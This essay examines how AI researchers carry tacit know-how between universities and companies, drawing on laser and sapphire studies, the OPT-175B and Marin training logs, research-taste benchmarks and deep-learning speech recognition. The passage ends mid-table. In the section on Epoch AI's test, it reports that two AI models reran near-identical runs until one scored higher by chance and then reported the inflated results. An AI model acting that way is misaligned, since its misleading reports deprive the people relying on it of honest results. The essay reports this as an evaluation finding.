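# How researchers moving between universities and technology companies carry tacit knowledge in AI

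## What tacit knowledge is and why it moves with people

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers often move between universities and technology companies. Some leave a professorship for a company laboratory, some come back, and some hold a post in each place at once. They take what they have learned with them, and part of it exists nowhere else. AI researchers publish papers and often release their code, but a good researcher also knows things that neither contains, such as how to sense early that an expensive training run is going wrong.

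Tacit knowledge is know-how that a person can use but has not written down, or cannot fully write down. Codified knowledge is set out in papers, code, manuals or patents so that a stranger can use it, and codification means turning tacit knowledge into codified knowledge. The distinction matters because of mobility, meaning any change in where a researcher works, whether permanent, temporary or part-time. A company can download a university's papers, but it may be able to get the tacit knowledge only from people who already have it. If so, where researchers work strongly affects what each organization can do.

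The classic evidence on that "if" comes from physics, and from small sets of laboratories that a sociologist could visit and question.

### Knowing more than one can tell

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist who turned to philosophy. He developed it in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) and *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). In the second book he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell", a line people still quote.

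Tacit knowledge is easiest to see in skills. Polanyi (1962) points out in *Tacit Knowing* that a cyclist may ride well with no idea, or quite the wrong idea, of how she stays upright. He explains that she attends to the ride and merely relies on the many small muscular acts that make it up. He called her knowledge of the ride focal and her knowledge of the muscular acts subsidiary, and he held that nobody can know the same thing in both ways at once. A batsman who looks at his bat instead of the ball misses the stroke. Experts therefore have trouble writing their skills down, because they lose their grasp of a skill while they inspect its parts.

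Polanyi addressed two obvious objections. Motion studies can break a skilled movement into its parts, but the worker had the skill before anyone did the study, and a learner who has mastered every part must still find the knack of putting them together. Teachers do pass skills on, but they depend on the pupil's own effort to make sense of the instructions, and through that effort the pupil discovers what the teacher never managed to tell.

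Tacit knowledge includes trained recognition as well as physical skill. Medical textbooks list the symptoms of a disease, but students still have to learn at the bedside what the disease looks like. A taxonomist needs years of practice to classify new insects reliably. For people who work at computers, this kind of recognition is a closer comparison than cycling.

Polanyi saw the same thing in factories. In *Personal Knowledge* he recalled watching a newly imported machine for blowing light bulbs in Hungary, which failed for a whole year to produce a single flawless bulb while its exact counterpart ran well in Germany. He also had a part in several industrial patents, including one for a krypton lamp, but left this work off the curriculum vitae he sent to Manchester when he sought a chair in physical chemistry (Beira, 2026, *Michael Polanyi and Technology*). Polanyi thought universities were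 poor places for invention. In a passage that Beira reprints, he wrote that only people "struggling daily in the dust and heat of practical life" could properly sense most applied problems. If he was right, researchers in universities and companies come to know different things, and those who move in either direction can bring something new.

### Lasers, sapphire and the limits of print

In *The TEA Set*, the British sociologist Harry Collins (1974) studied tacit knowledge by following laboratories as they tried to copy a new device, the transversely excited atmospheric pressure carbon dioxide (TEA) laser. A Canadian defence laboratory had first run one in early 1968 and kept it secret until 1970. In the summer of 1971, Collins located two government laboratories and five university departments in Britain that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He found them by asking each for the names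 of others, and a questionnaire sent to every physics department in the country turned up no more. He interviewed members of all seven and later visited the five North American laboratories that had helped bring the technique to Britain. He could easily tell whether a laboratory had succeeded, because its laser either worked or did not.

Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, even counting preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories in his study that learned to build one did so through contact with a laboratory that already had one running, by visiting, telephoning, or sending or receiving people. Of the twelve transfers he mapped, four involved a longer stay, such as a visiting fellowship, a student placement or a period of work at the source. Contact was therefore necessary, and moving was one form of it. The other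 eight transfers involved no long stay, though they often succeeded only after failed attempts and further visits.

Scientists deliberately left some information out of their papers. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always gives enough to prove the authors did it, "but never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Hosts withheld information from visitors more politely, by answering their questions but volunteering nothing, so a visitor who did not know what mattered could not ask about it.

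But much of it was the experts' own ignorance. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very exact. A laboratory that took this seriously found the job impossible. Another British group had filed the shapes roughly from templates, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated the loss from not knowing this at perhaps six months and £2,000. He gave another example in an interview for Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). A circuit diagram does not show how long a wire should be. People who worked from the diagram stood the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made its lead to the upper electrode too long for the laser to fire. People who had seen a working laser built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

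Go-betweens helped only if they had built a TEA laser themselves. Respondents described two attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built one, and both failed. This evidence suggests that an employer who wants a laboratory's know-how should recruit the person who built the equipment, who may well not be the person who explains it best.

Collins's evidence comes from twelve transfers of one device, so it may not generalize. He called the case probably "untypically suitable" for his argument, because the field was so new that scientists had learned little of the craft in their training, and because so much of the skill lay in visible apparatus. He also accepted that someone might reinvent the laser without help.

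*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, a later study by Collins (2001), traces one technique for measuring how long a sapphire crystal rings after something sets it vibrating. Physicists express this as a quality factor, or Q; a higher Q means a longer ring. For about twenty years, a group at Moscow State University had reported values of up to 400 million. Until 1999, nobody outside Moscow had got beyond about 50 million, and some Western scientists doubted the Russian figures. A team from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow in the summer of 1998, and a Moscow physicist then worked for a week in Glasgow, but neither visit produced a high reading. He returned for another week in June 1999, and the group measured a Q above 100 million.

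The Glasgow team learned to hang the crystal on a much shorter thread and to stop wasting hours pumping the chamber down to its lowest pressure for trial runs. They also learned to grease a fine silk thread, sometimes by drawing it behind an ear. Above all, they learned patience. They had been inclined to accept a reading after a morning of similar results, but the visitor would go on for days, changing one thing after another by tiny amounts. Parts of this were already in print, since the Russians' own book mentioned pork fat and included a drawing with a short thread, though a reader could easily take the drawing for a schematic.

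The visits also built trust. After the first exchange, the Glasgow physicists were sure that the Russian results were real, although they had not seen any themselves, and this belief kept them going through months of failure. Knowing that a thing can be done, and roughly how hard it is, is a useful part of knowing how to do it.

### What one person can carry

Collins later sorted tacit knowledge into three categories by the reason it stays unwritten, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010). Pinch (2013), in *Tacit knowledge and realism and constructivism in the writings of Harry Collins*, considers the book arguably Collins's most complete account of the subject.

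Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that someone could write down but has not, perhaps to keep a secret or because nobody realised the reader needed it. The length of the laser's wire is an example. Somatic tacit knowledge is skill that depends on a particular body and brain, such as balancing on a bicycle, though scientists might one day explain it fully. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group, like the rules of a living language, and Collins saw no way to make it explicit. In Taber's (2013) summary, Collins sees individuals as "parasites" that feed on knowledge located in society.

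One person can carry relational knowledge in full and, if willing to talk, pass it on in an afternoon. A person can also carry bodily skill in full, but colleagues can acquire it only by practising themselves. Collective knowledge is harder to carry, because a researcher who leaves a group stays fluent in its ways while the group goes on changing. According to Taber, Collins counted as collective some of the craft knowledge that laboratories share only when they exchange people. Collins judged that researchers in Moscow and Glasgow already spoke the same broad "language of science", so the visitor had to supply only the rest. A lone recruit to a place that works quite differently has more to supply and is less likely to manage it.

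### The objection that "tacit" means "not yet written down"

Some economists think the word "tacit" explains too little. *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* (Cowan, David and Foray, 2000) offered what it called "the skeptical economist's guide" to tacit knowledge and sought to tighten economists' use of the term. The sceptics argue, roughly, that much of what passes for tacit is knowledge that nobody has yet found worth writing down. Writing a good manual takes an expert's time, and the effort is worthwhile only if enough people will read it. How much knowledge stays tacit therefore depends largely on costs and incentives. If those changed, documents could convey much of the knowledge that now moves when people change jobs.

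Much of this is right, and Collins's own cases support it. Once someone has noticed that the length of the wire matters, anyone can publish it. Collins lists several ways a difficult procedure becomes routine. For example, scientists may come to recognise what they were doing and can then describe it, or someone may package the whole procedure as a "turnkey" device that a novice can run. Two Canadian firms were soon manufacturing TEA lasers. Program code is an unusually strong form of such packaging, since a stranger can run a copy without understanding how its programmers arrived at it.

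But experts cannot write down what they have not noticed. The electrode makers were sincere but wrong about their tolerances, and a better incentive to document the process would have led them to describe the same mistake in more detail. Readers also need skill to use even a full account. When a journal printed unusually detailed instructions for a TEA laser, with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, one American university laboratory tried to follow them. Collins reports that its members first telephoned the authors to ask whether the tolerances were really correct, and decided after the call to change the material of the electrodes. Written accounts always lag behind research, too, because it keeps producing new procedures that nobody yet fully understands.

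The debate over whether tacit knowledge can in principle be written down matters less for the study of mobility than it seems to, because a laboratory that needs a technique this year can't use documentation that might exist in five years. But the sceptics do establish that the advantage of hiring someone with tacit knowledge is temporary. It should be greatest while a method is new and shrink as papers, code and products begin to convey what the recruit knows.

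### From a move to a transfer

Know-how transfers through mobility in four steps. A researcher acquires it at the source, moves, and applies it at the destination, where colleagues learn it. The sapphire measurements went through all four. The Moscow physicist had developed his skill over years, brought it to Glasgow and used it there. A member of the Glasgow team later repeated the measurement at Stanford, on an American-grown crystal, with no Russian present.

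A new recruit's know-how can easily fail to spread. The recruit may do excellent work alone while colleagues work as they did before, and if the recruit then leaves, the know-how leaves too. Colleagues may be too busy to watch, or the recruit may want to stay indispensable and, like the laser builders, answer questions but volunteer nothing. Researchers who study hiring therefore look for learning by hiring, which is an organisation's gain in knowledge beyond the recruit's own output. If a company publishes more papers after hiring a productive scientist, that alone isn't evidence of such a gain, because the extra papers may be the scientist's own.

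Whether colleagues learn from a recruit depends partly on what they already know. Collins found that the number of visits a laboratory needed varied somewhat with its initial expertise. In 1990, Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal used the term absorptive capacity for an organisation's ability to recognise, take in and use outside knowledge, which depends on what it already knows. The employers with the most to learn from a recruit may therefore be the least able to do so, which is a problem for those hoping to enter a field by hiring.

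Researchers move in several ways, and the arrangements differ in how much time they allow for learning and in what the source gives up:

- In a permanent hire, a researcher leaves one employer for another. The destination has years in which to learn, and the source loses the person. When many more go from universities to companies than come back, people speak of a brain drain.
- In a return, a researcher goes back to a university after a period in a company, or the reverse, with know-how acquired in the meantime.
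- On sabbatical or leave, an academic works at a company for a limited time and keeps the university post.
- In an internship, a student works at a company, typically for some months, and then goes back to finish a degree.
- In a joint appointment, also called dual affiliation, one person holds a university post and a company post at once and can carry know-how both ways every week.

The length of a stay plausibly affects what knowledge is transferred. *International researcher mobility and knowledge transfer in the social sciences and humanities* (Coey, 2017) links the type and duration of researchers' stays abroad to different results, and separates the exchange of codified knowledge from the sharing of more tacit practices. However, it studied European PhD graduates in fields far from AI. The Glasgow physicists needed only three separate weeks with their Russian colleague and his group,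 spread over a year, but they were specialists who had been failing at the same measurement and knew exactly what they wanted to see.

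## What AI researchers know that papers and code leave out

An AI researcher who changes jobs mostly carries judgement about decisions that commit a lot of computing or time. For example, an engineer knows what to do when a training run goes wrong after a month of computing, and a theorist can tell which of a dozen possible questions is worth a month of work. Readers of a paper usually learn what its authors decided, but much less about how they knew what to do.

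A large language model is a huge set of numbers, called parameters. To train it, a program feeds it a batch of text, measures how badly it predicted each next token (a word or piece of a word), and slightly adjusts every parameter in the direction that would have reduced the error. Researchers call the error the loss and the size of the adjustment the learning rate. The program repeats this for weeks on hundreds or thousands of chips and periodically saves a checkpoint, a full copy from which the run can restart.

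### The OPT-175B run

In late 2021 a team at Meta trained OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion parameters, to roughly match OpenAI's GPT-3. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) described the model in *OPT*, and Meta also released the logbook of the engineers who kept the run going. Meta AI said in *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* that the notes would help others build on the work and would reveal the "human overhead" involved. The paper gives three paragraphs to the problems recorded in the logbook, which is 114 pages long according to *OPT-175B*, a web page on Glenn Lockwood's site.

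The worst problem was divergence, when the loss climbs and does not come back down. An engineer who sees the loss jump has to guess whether it will recover by itself. Waiting on a run that won't recover wastes computing, as does intervening unnecessarily.

The team found that two other readings tended to go wrong along with the loss. The first was a scaling factor. The chips stored much of the model in 16-bit numbers, which cannot hold very small values, so the program multiplied the loss by this factor to keep its calculations in range, adjusting it during training. When the run diverged, the factor fell sharply towards zero. The second reading was the size of the signals in the model's last layer, which spiked.

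The engineers used both readings to choose a restart point. The latest checkpoint may be a bad choice because the trouble can start before it appears in the loss. They went back to a checkpoint where the scaling factor was still at least 1 and from which the last layer's signals would shrink instead of growing without limit. Because the second condition depends on what happens after the restart, they presumably sometimes had to try a checkpoint and watch the signals. They then lowered the learning rate and resumed training. Early in the run, they also lowered the cap on the size of any single update from 1.0 to 0.3.

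The researchers also tried other changes during the run. They replaced the optimiser, the rule that adjusts the model in response to its errors, with a simpler one, but switched back when progress soon stalled. Resetting the scaling factor fixed some divergences but not others. A newer version of the training software eased the pressure on the signals and made the run faster.

Readers of the paper by Zhang and colleagues learn to restart from an earlier checkpoint with a lower learning rate when training diverges, but not how long the engineers watched a rising loss before restarting or which divergences a restart could fix. For the exact details of the tighter gradient clipping, the paper refers readers to the logbook.

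Broken hardware also took up a lot of the team's time. The run used 992 chips. In two months, failures forced at least 35 manual restarts, and the engineers took more than 100 machines out of service. For each manual restart, they paused the run, tested for faulty machines, set those aside and resumed from the last checkpoint. Zhang and colleagues estimate that another 70 or more restarts happened automatically. The whole calculation would have taken about 34 days at the best speed they reported, but it took 63. *OPT-175B* puts the share of time the run was making progress at 52 to 59 percent, which is probably a little low because the run cannot have gone at its best speed throughout.

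The team's choice of data shows how little a methods section can convey. The team dropped several parts of the Pile, a public collection of texts. Some had made the updates spike in trials with a model of 1.3 billion parameters, and others the team "otherwise deemed unsuitable". What remained went through "additional ad-hoc whitespace normalization", a step nobody could repeat from that description. In relying on the trials, the team also assumed that text which destabilizes a small model will destabilize one 130 times larger. That assumption is sensible but doesn't always hold, and the abstract of a talk about the project at @Scale, an engineering conference, lists the limits of small-scale experiments among its topics.

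### A problem that two trial runs missed

Marin, an open project that publishes its training experiments, began training a model with 32 billion parameters in 2025, after trials at 22 billion and 70 billion had both been "buttery smooth". The 32-billion run became unstable. A version with another optimiser, Muon, seems to have gone wrong slightly later.

The developers fixed the problem with a known technique called QK norm. A language model calculates how much each earlier word matters to the current one by comparing lists of numbers called queries and keys. If these numbers grow too large, the comparisons become extreme and training can become unstable. QK norm rescales the numbers to a standard size before the model compares them. The developers had known it was a good idea but had thought their model didn't need it.

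They then chose to add QK norm to the half-trained model rather than start again. They kept the optimiser's record of past updates and raised the learning rate again from a low value, accepting that training might diverge and that they might have to throw the result away. The loss returned to its earlier trajectory within about 6.5 billion tokens and settled slightly below it.

A final paper could reduce all this to one line in a list of the model's features, saying that it has QK norm. Readers wouldn't learn that two smooth trials had failed to show the need for it, or that it can be added halfway through training with modest drawbacks. One of those trials was more than twice the size of the real run, so size alone doesn't make a trial a good guide. Length may matter too, since some faults take a long time to build up.

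Researchers learn a good deal from failed training runs but seldom write papers about them. The team behind OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, had a 70-billion-parameter run fail in early 2024. The newsletter Interconnects interviewed team members mainly about the search for stability that followed and the "many little decisions" involved in building a language model. An employer who hires someone from such a team also gains that person's knowledge of what didn't work.

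### What theorists carry

Theoretical know-how is partly a sense of what one can safely ignore. Suppose an engineer has found a good learning rate for a small model and wants one for a model four times as wide. Each unit in a layer multiplies its *n* inputs by weights and adds them up:

*y* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *wₙxₙ*

With AdamW, the optimiser used to train OPT-175B, one step moves every weight by very roughly the same amount, the learning rate *η*. The direction of each weight's move depends on the sign of its input, so the effects on the output *y* add up instead of cancelling. With *n* inputs, *y* shifts by about *η* times *n* times the typical size of an input. In a layer four times as wide, the same learning rate therefore shifts *y* four times as far, and dividing the learning rate by four keeps the shift the same.

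This argument ignores the number of layers, the size of the batches, the length of training and nearly everything else. OPT's published settings offer one way to check whether that matters. The largest model was 16 times as wide as the smallest, so the rule would cut the learning rate from 0.0006 to about 0.00004. The team started with 0.00012, three times as much, and later had to lower it. They had used a lower rate, 0.00008, for the smaller 66-billion-parameter model, and they don't explain the difference where they list the settings.

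A theorist might not have saved the engineers much trouble, because the batches were also four times as large, and larger batches usually tolerate larger steps. The rule also assumes that the engineers scale the starting weights to match. Anyone can look up the rule, but it is harder to know how far to trust it for a particular model.

A theorist may also recognise a practical problem as an old one. Engineers want to know how many chips are worth using at once, which depends partly on how large a batch is worth processing. A theorist can treat batch size as a sampling problem from standard statistics. Each update is an average over the examples in the batch, and the random error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. Once that error is small, adding examples improves the update very little.

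The third skill is asking questions specific enough to test. When a training run diverges, for example, a researcher might ask whether the last layer's signals start growing before the loss does, rather than just why the run diverged. Anyone with the run's records can check this, and the answer helps to choose a checkpoint.

AI models offer indirect evidence of how hard it is to turn a topic into a workable plan. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six language models the literature of four AI fields up to the end of 2025 and had them write more than 90,000 research proposals. They then compared the proposals with papers that people in those fields published in 2026. The models often arrived at the same problems and motivations as people, but much more rarely at the same concrete approaches and research plans. Overall, the models reached only 18 percent of the human level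 on ideas.

That number needs some care because the human level, which is how well the 2026 papers match one another, was itself only 11 to 14 percent, and several of the models were small, cheap ones. Researchers can also have good ideas that nobody else has, so Zhong and colleagues asked experts to rate proposals without knowing who wrote them. The proposals that matched no human paper received the lowest ratings.

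### How much is still tacit

People have written down far more of the engineering side than they had in 2021. *Resources* (2024), a list of public training logbooks, calls them one of the best sources for learning to handle instability. Courses also cover the engineering. Foreman (2026), in *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*, taught a class at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States on "what works, what breaks, and what it costs". He spent about half an hour on getting a run started, including preparing data and dividing the work among chips, and about an hour on keeping it running, including the choice of batch size, checkpoints, hardware failures and automatic restarts.

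Some of this know-how is now built into software. Meta trained its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips and had 419 unexpected failures in 54 days, about 99 percent of which were handled by automated systems. Three years earlier, Meta's engineers had restarted training by hand after many such failures. Employers now have much less reason to hire someone for that skill.

The Marin run shows the limits of written guidance, because its developers knew the remedy before they needed it. A guide can list twenty sensible precautions, but each one takes time or computing, and someone still has to decide which ones a particular run needs. Tests that compare AI models with researchers now focus mainly on that kind of judgement.

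### Research taste, and whether a person must carry it

AI researchers use the term "research taste" for the judgement involved in choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results. *TastyBench*, a proposal for measuring it, classifies designing and interpreting experiments as tactical taste, or "choosing how to climb the mountain".

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this tactical part in *TasteVal* on eight new problems, such as selecting training data or improving an existing model. They divided the work so that programming skill would not decide the outcome. The model being tested described experiments in words and interpreted the results, while the same second AI model always wrote the code and ran it on a single chip. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of chip time. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI,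 Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts tried each problem under the same conditions, with no AI help in designing experiments, and the best human attempt became the standard.

The score is the expert's computing time divided by the model's for the same result, so a model that takes 10 hours when the expert takes 20 scores 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3. Each attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because there were only eight problems and the results varied enormously between them. There is stronger evidence for the trend, with the best models' scores doubling about every three months since December 2025.

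The experts were still better at telling real improvements from chance. The strongest of them began by measuring how much a result varied by chance and later ignored any improvement smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. Newcomers pick up this sort of habit from careful colleagues, but anyone who has noticed it can write it down in a sentence, as with the length of the laser's wire.

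Jaffe and Sherburn did not test the choice of problems, and the problems they used came with a quick, reliable score. On four of them, they also hid the scoring method, which is closer to ordinary research. The score of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, but with only four problems the drop could be due to chance.

Epoch AI, a research group, set a harder task, and the models did much worse. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours of chip time each, without internet access, to invent a new way of improving a language model after its main training. Epoch compared the results with a method people had recently invented, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither Sol nor Fable 5 had seen the paper about it. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's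 gain, but it also slowed training down. At equal running times it achieved 15 percent, and Sol seems to have done this by copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

Both models also repeated nearly identical runs until one scored higher by chance, then reported the inflated results. Fable 5's output described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". An employer who relied on these models would therefore still need someone who can tell a real gain from a lucky one, as the experts did in *TasteVal*.

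Epoch AI then tested GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the paper, and in a separate experiment gave Fable 5 the full text. None of these models matched the published result. This looks a lot like the case of the laser builders who had written instructions but could not get a laser to fire. But the models may have been poor at carrying out a method that the paper describes adequately. Giving the same paper to human newcomers would help distinguish between these explanations. Epoch AI also tested only one invention, and another might have been easier to find.

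The two tests conflict less than their headlines suggest. The models in *TasteVal* won mostly by combining and adjusting known methods. Jaffe and Sherburn had 540 of the models' final answers classified and found none that contained a component new to the literature. The experts' answers contained none either, so the test cannot show that people are more inventive than models. It does show that a company no longer needs an expert to search known methods well when a clear score guides the search. A company that wants only this kind of search can rent a model for a few hundred dollars, and a recruit whose main strength is tuning has less to offer than a year ago.

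Finding a new method, or picking a problem worth the effort, still seems to need a person. The company Prime Intellect ran a similar experiment and also saw no fundamentally new method. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* summarises two case studies from July 2026 in which AI agents did all the engineering on unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both results. Models are also weaker than researchers at judging other people's plans. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60 percent of 92 pairs, where guessing would give 50. The researchers would agree with one another on an estimated 77 percent, even after discussing their differences and dropping the pairs they felt unsure about. Taste is therefore partly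 personal even among experts, and two employers who hire for it may get researchers who disagree.

Most researchers now work with an AI model, which makes it harder to compare what they know themselves. In METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a training script using one of two randomly assigned Claude models. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight. Some of this advantage came from the model, which any employer can get without hiring anyone.

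Models might eventually learn judgement that nobody has put into words. In *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) fine-tuned language models on journals' publication decisions. In a test on research pitches in management, eleven leading models without this training did barely better than chance, while the fine-tuned models did better than both those models and human experts. Choosing papers for management journals is very different from working in an AI laboratory, and editors' choices are not always right. But a company with years of training logs and rejected proposals could try the same method to keep some of a departing researcher's judgement, while a university that hired the researcher would not get the logs.

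## From universities into companies: how academic methods became products

Between 2009 and 2012, several large companies rebuilt their speech recognition around a kind of neural network that a university group had learned to train. The professor who led the group and some of his students worked with the companies or inside them, and people from both the university and the companies later described what each side had contributed. Their accounts help distinguish what the researchers brought from what anyone could have read in the group's papers.

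### The system the companies already had

A speech recogniser cuts a recording into short slices, called frames, and describes each frame with a few dozen numbers that summarise its mix of frequencies. It then works out which words could have produced those frames. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes the two statistical models that most recognisers used for this.

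A hidden Markov model handled the timing. It represents a word as a chain of speech sounds and each sound as a shorter chain of states, typically three, for its beginning, middle and end. When a speaker drags out a vowel, the model stays longer in that vowel's states. The states are "hidden" because the program receives only the audio and has to infer them.

A Gaussian mixture model measured how well a frame fitted a state. It described the typical frames from each state as a sum of bell curves, 40 per state in one Microsoft system. A program called the decoder then searched for the words whose states best fitted the frames, favouring common word sequences.

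A speech sound varies with its neighbours, so the "t" in "tea" differs from the "t" in "tree". Engineers therefore gave each sound separate states for different neighbours, then merged the states that were nearly alike. This left thousands of context-dependent states, which they called senones.

Engineers knew the weaknesses of mixtures well. Each bell curve learns only from the small share of the data near it, and the usual kind of mixture works badly when its input numbers rise and fall together, as those from neighbouring frames do. Giving a mixture several frames at once therefore helped little. But engineers had spent decades refining these systems, and it was hard for new methods to beat them. About twenty years earlier, researchers had tried neural networks with a single layer of units between input and output, and the improvement had been too small to justify switching.

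### What Toronto and the companies each had

In 2006, Geoffrey Hinton's group at the University of Toronto published a way to train networks with many layers. In the first stage, called pretraining, each layer learns patterns in the layer below it from unlabelled examples. The whole network then learns from labelled examples. In 2009, Hinton's students Abdel-rahman Mohamed and George Dahl tried this on TIMIT, a small public collection of recorded sentences with about three hours of training data. Their network recognised individual speech sounds slightly better than any previously reported single system.

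That rival system came from Li Deng at Microsoft Research, who had worked for about a decade on models of how the mouth and throat move from one sound to the next. His model was accurate but took too much computing to run. In the slides *Industrial Impact of Deep Learning*, Deng (2014) recalls that Microsoft "could not ship" it and that he found this very frustrating, so he had a reason to look for another approach.

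Deng could also judge what he found, because he had published work on neural networks for speech in 1994. He had been a professor at the University of Waterloo in Ontario until he moved to Microsoft in 1999, so the company had already gained this absorptive capacity by hiring one person from a university.

Companies also had things that Toronto lacked. Microsoft had invested heavily in its decoder. Google had a working voice service that gave its researchers about 5,870 hours of training speech. IBM had a long procedure for adjusting the input numbers to each speaker.

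### Who went where

In *Deep Speech Recognition* (2013), Deng dates the collaboration to the 2008 meeting of NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, where he and Hinton "reconnected". Microsoft began exploring deep networks in early 2009. Hinton came to Microsoft Research that year, and in December he, Deng and Deng's colleague Dong Yu ran a workshop on deep learning for speech.

Some specialists were unimpressed. Deng reports that one invitee asked for a week to decide, then answered that it was "not worth my time to fly to Vancouver for this". Another said it was crazy to treat a sound wave like the pixels of an image, because this was more like trying to recognise pictures from photons. These specialists could have read everything the Toronto group had published, but they saw no reason to act on it.

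Dahl joined Yu's team as an intern in June 2010, according to *Speech Recognition Leaps Forward* (Chang, 2011), an article for Microsoft's website. Yu told Chang that Dahl brought "a lot of insight on how DNNs [deep neural networks] work" and "strong experience in training" them. The team had a deep network working on spoken web searches by August, according to Deng's timeline.

Yu presented the result to colleagues at Microsoft Research Asia in October 2010. The talk excited Frank Seide, a senior researcher there, and he joined the project. He brought experience with large recognition systems and their benchmarks. In March 2011 the team succeeded on Switchboard, a public test made up of telephone conversations.

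The records of the other two students' company work are less exact. Mohamed wrote two conference papers with Microsoft researchers in 2010 and another with IBM researchers in 2013, but he could have done so without working on site at either company. Hinton and colleagues credit Navdeep Jaitly with leading the experiments on Google's voice service. Jaitly (2013) lists a paper on finding useful features in raw speech signals on his Toronto web page, so he arrived with relevant experience. In his Nobel lecture, *Boltzmann Machines*, Hinton (2024) recalled that his students joined several leading speech groups and that Google put the method into production in 2012.

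All of these witnesses had a stake in the story. Deng and Chang worked for Microsoft and give the company a central role, while Hinton puts more weight on what his students showed in 2009. But they agree on the order of events, and Microsoft's staff had no obvious reason to exaggerate what an intern had taught them.

### Three quick fixes

Deng's model started from the words and generated the sound, by simulating the movements that a speaker would make. To recognise speech, a program had to run this reasoning backwards, which was where the computing went. Deng lists three quick fixes, or "kluges", that came with Hinton's visit in 2009:

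1. Stop modelling the movement of speech. Treat each frame as separate, but show the network a wider window of sound around it, so that it gets some of the same information.
2. Reverse the direction. Have the network go from the sound to the states, with no attempt to generate the sound.
3. Since nobody knew how to train so deep a network directly, start it off with Toronto's pretraining.

The first two fixes discarded what Deng's group had worked on for years. An outsider could propose dropping that work more easily than a member of the group, and speech researchers could not have learned from a paper about images which of their own ideas to drop. The fixes were also rough. By 2014, researchers had replaced the first with networks that carry information forward from frame to frame, and had found the third unnecessary when they had plenty of data. Deng still considered the second unfinished.

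Microsoft's researchers then compared the mistakes of the two models on TIMIT. The network got 23.4 percent of speech sounds wrong and Deng's model 24.8 percent, too small a gap to persuade a company to rebuild anything. But the two models made very different kinds of mistakes. The network made many new errors on short vowels, because its 11-frame window took in a lot of surrounding sound, but it did better elsewhere. Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury (2013), in *New Types of Deep Neural Network Learning for Speech Recognition*, write that this difference encouraged further work on networks. Microsoft could make the comparison because it had both models and someone who knew in detail how the older one behaved.

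### Thousands of outputs

Improvements on TIMIT often fail to carry over to real products. To recognise whole sentences spoken by strangers on noisy phones, the team had to connect the network to Microsoft's decoder.

Earlier networks had one output for each state of each basic speech sound, or 100 to 200 in all. After discussions with Deng and Alex Acero, who managed the group, Yu proposed giving the network an output for every senone. Seide told Chang that most specialists assumed a network could not learn to tell so many apart. According to Deng, the team originally wanted the change largely to preserve Microsoft's huge investment in its decoder, which already worked with senones. The change also turned out to make the system much more accurate.

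The two parts did not fit together directly. For each frame, the network estimates the probability of each state given the sound. The decoder needs the reverse, which is how probable the sound would be if the speaker were in that state. Bayes' rule connects them:

*p*(sound | state) = *p*(state | sound) × *p*(sound) / *p*(state)

The term *p*(sound) is the same for every state, so the program can ignore it when comparing them. The program then divides each of the network's outputs by how often that state occurs. Suppose silence makes up 30 percent of all frames and one rare senone makes up 0.01 percent. In one frame, the network gives silence a probability of 60 percent and the senone 1 percent. Dividing gives 2 for silence and 100 for the senone, so the sound is 50 times more probable under the senone. The decoder then combines this result with evidence from the words on either side.

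The rule is in textbooks, and researchers had used it with neural networks in the 1990s, but it still needed adjustment in practice. Unlike the other teams, Google's team found that they had to soften the frequencies before dividing. They chose the amount by trying many values together with two decoder settings.

The network also depended on the older system for its training. A network learns from frames labelled with the correct state, but nobody labels every frame in thousands of hours of speech by hand. The researchers instead had the old recogniser match each recording to its transcript and used the result as the labels. Hinton and colleagues report that in the web-search experiments, a more accurate old recogniser consistently produced a more accurate network. A group with expertise in networks but only a mediocre recogniser would therefore have started at a disadvantage.

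The networks were also slow because they used almost all of their parameters on every frame. One version took 1.6 seconds to process a second of speech, which is too slow for a live service. Engineers cut this to 0.21 seconds without losing accuracy by storing the parameters as 8-bit numbers and using fast instructions built into ordinary processors. A graphics chip took 0.066 seconds.

Deng describes the industrial contribution as knowledge of how to construct the huge set of outputs, make decoding efficient, reduce delays and "cut corner in making practical systems". In a table comparing neural networks with models like his own, he describes the implementation of his kind of model as more or less standardised and that of networks as full of "untold-tricks". The product needed unwritten know-how from both industry and neural network research.

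### How much the error rates fell

In their joint article, Hinton and colleagues at Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM compare old and new systems on five tasks, one of which has two test sets. The figures are percentages of words the system got wrong, except for Bing voice search, where they are percentages of whole sentences.

| Task | Company | Hours of training speech | Older system | Deep network | Relative reduction |
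|---|---|---|---|---|---|
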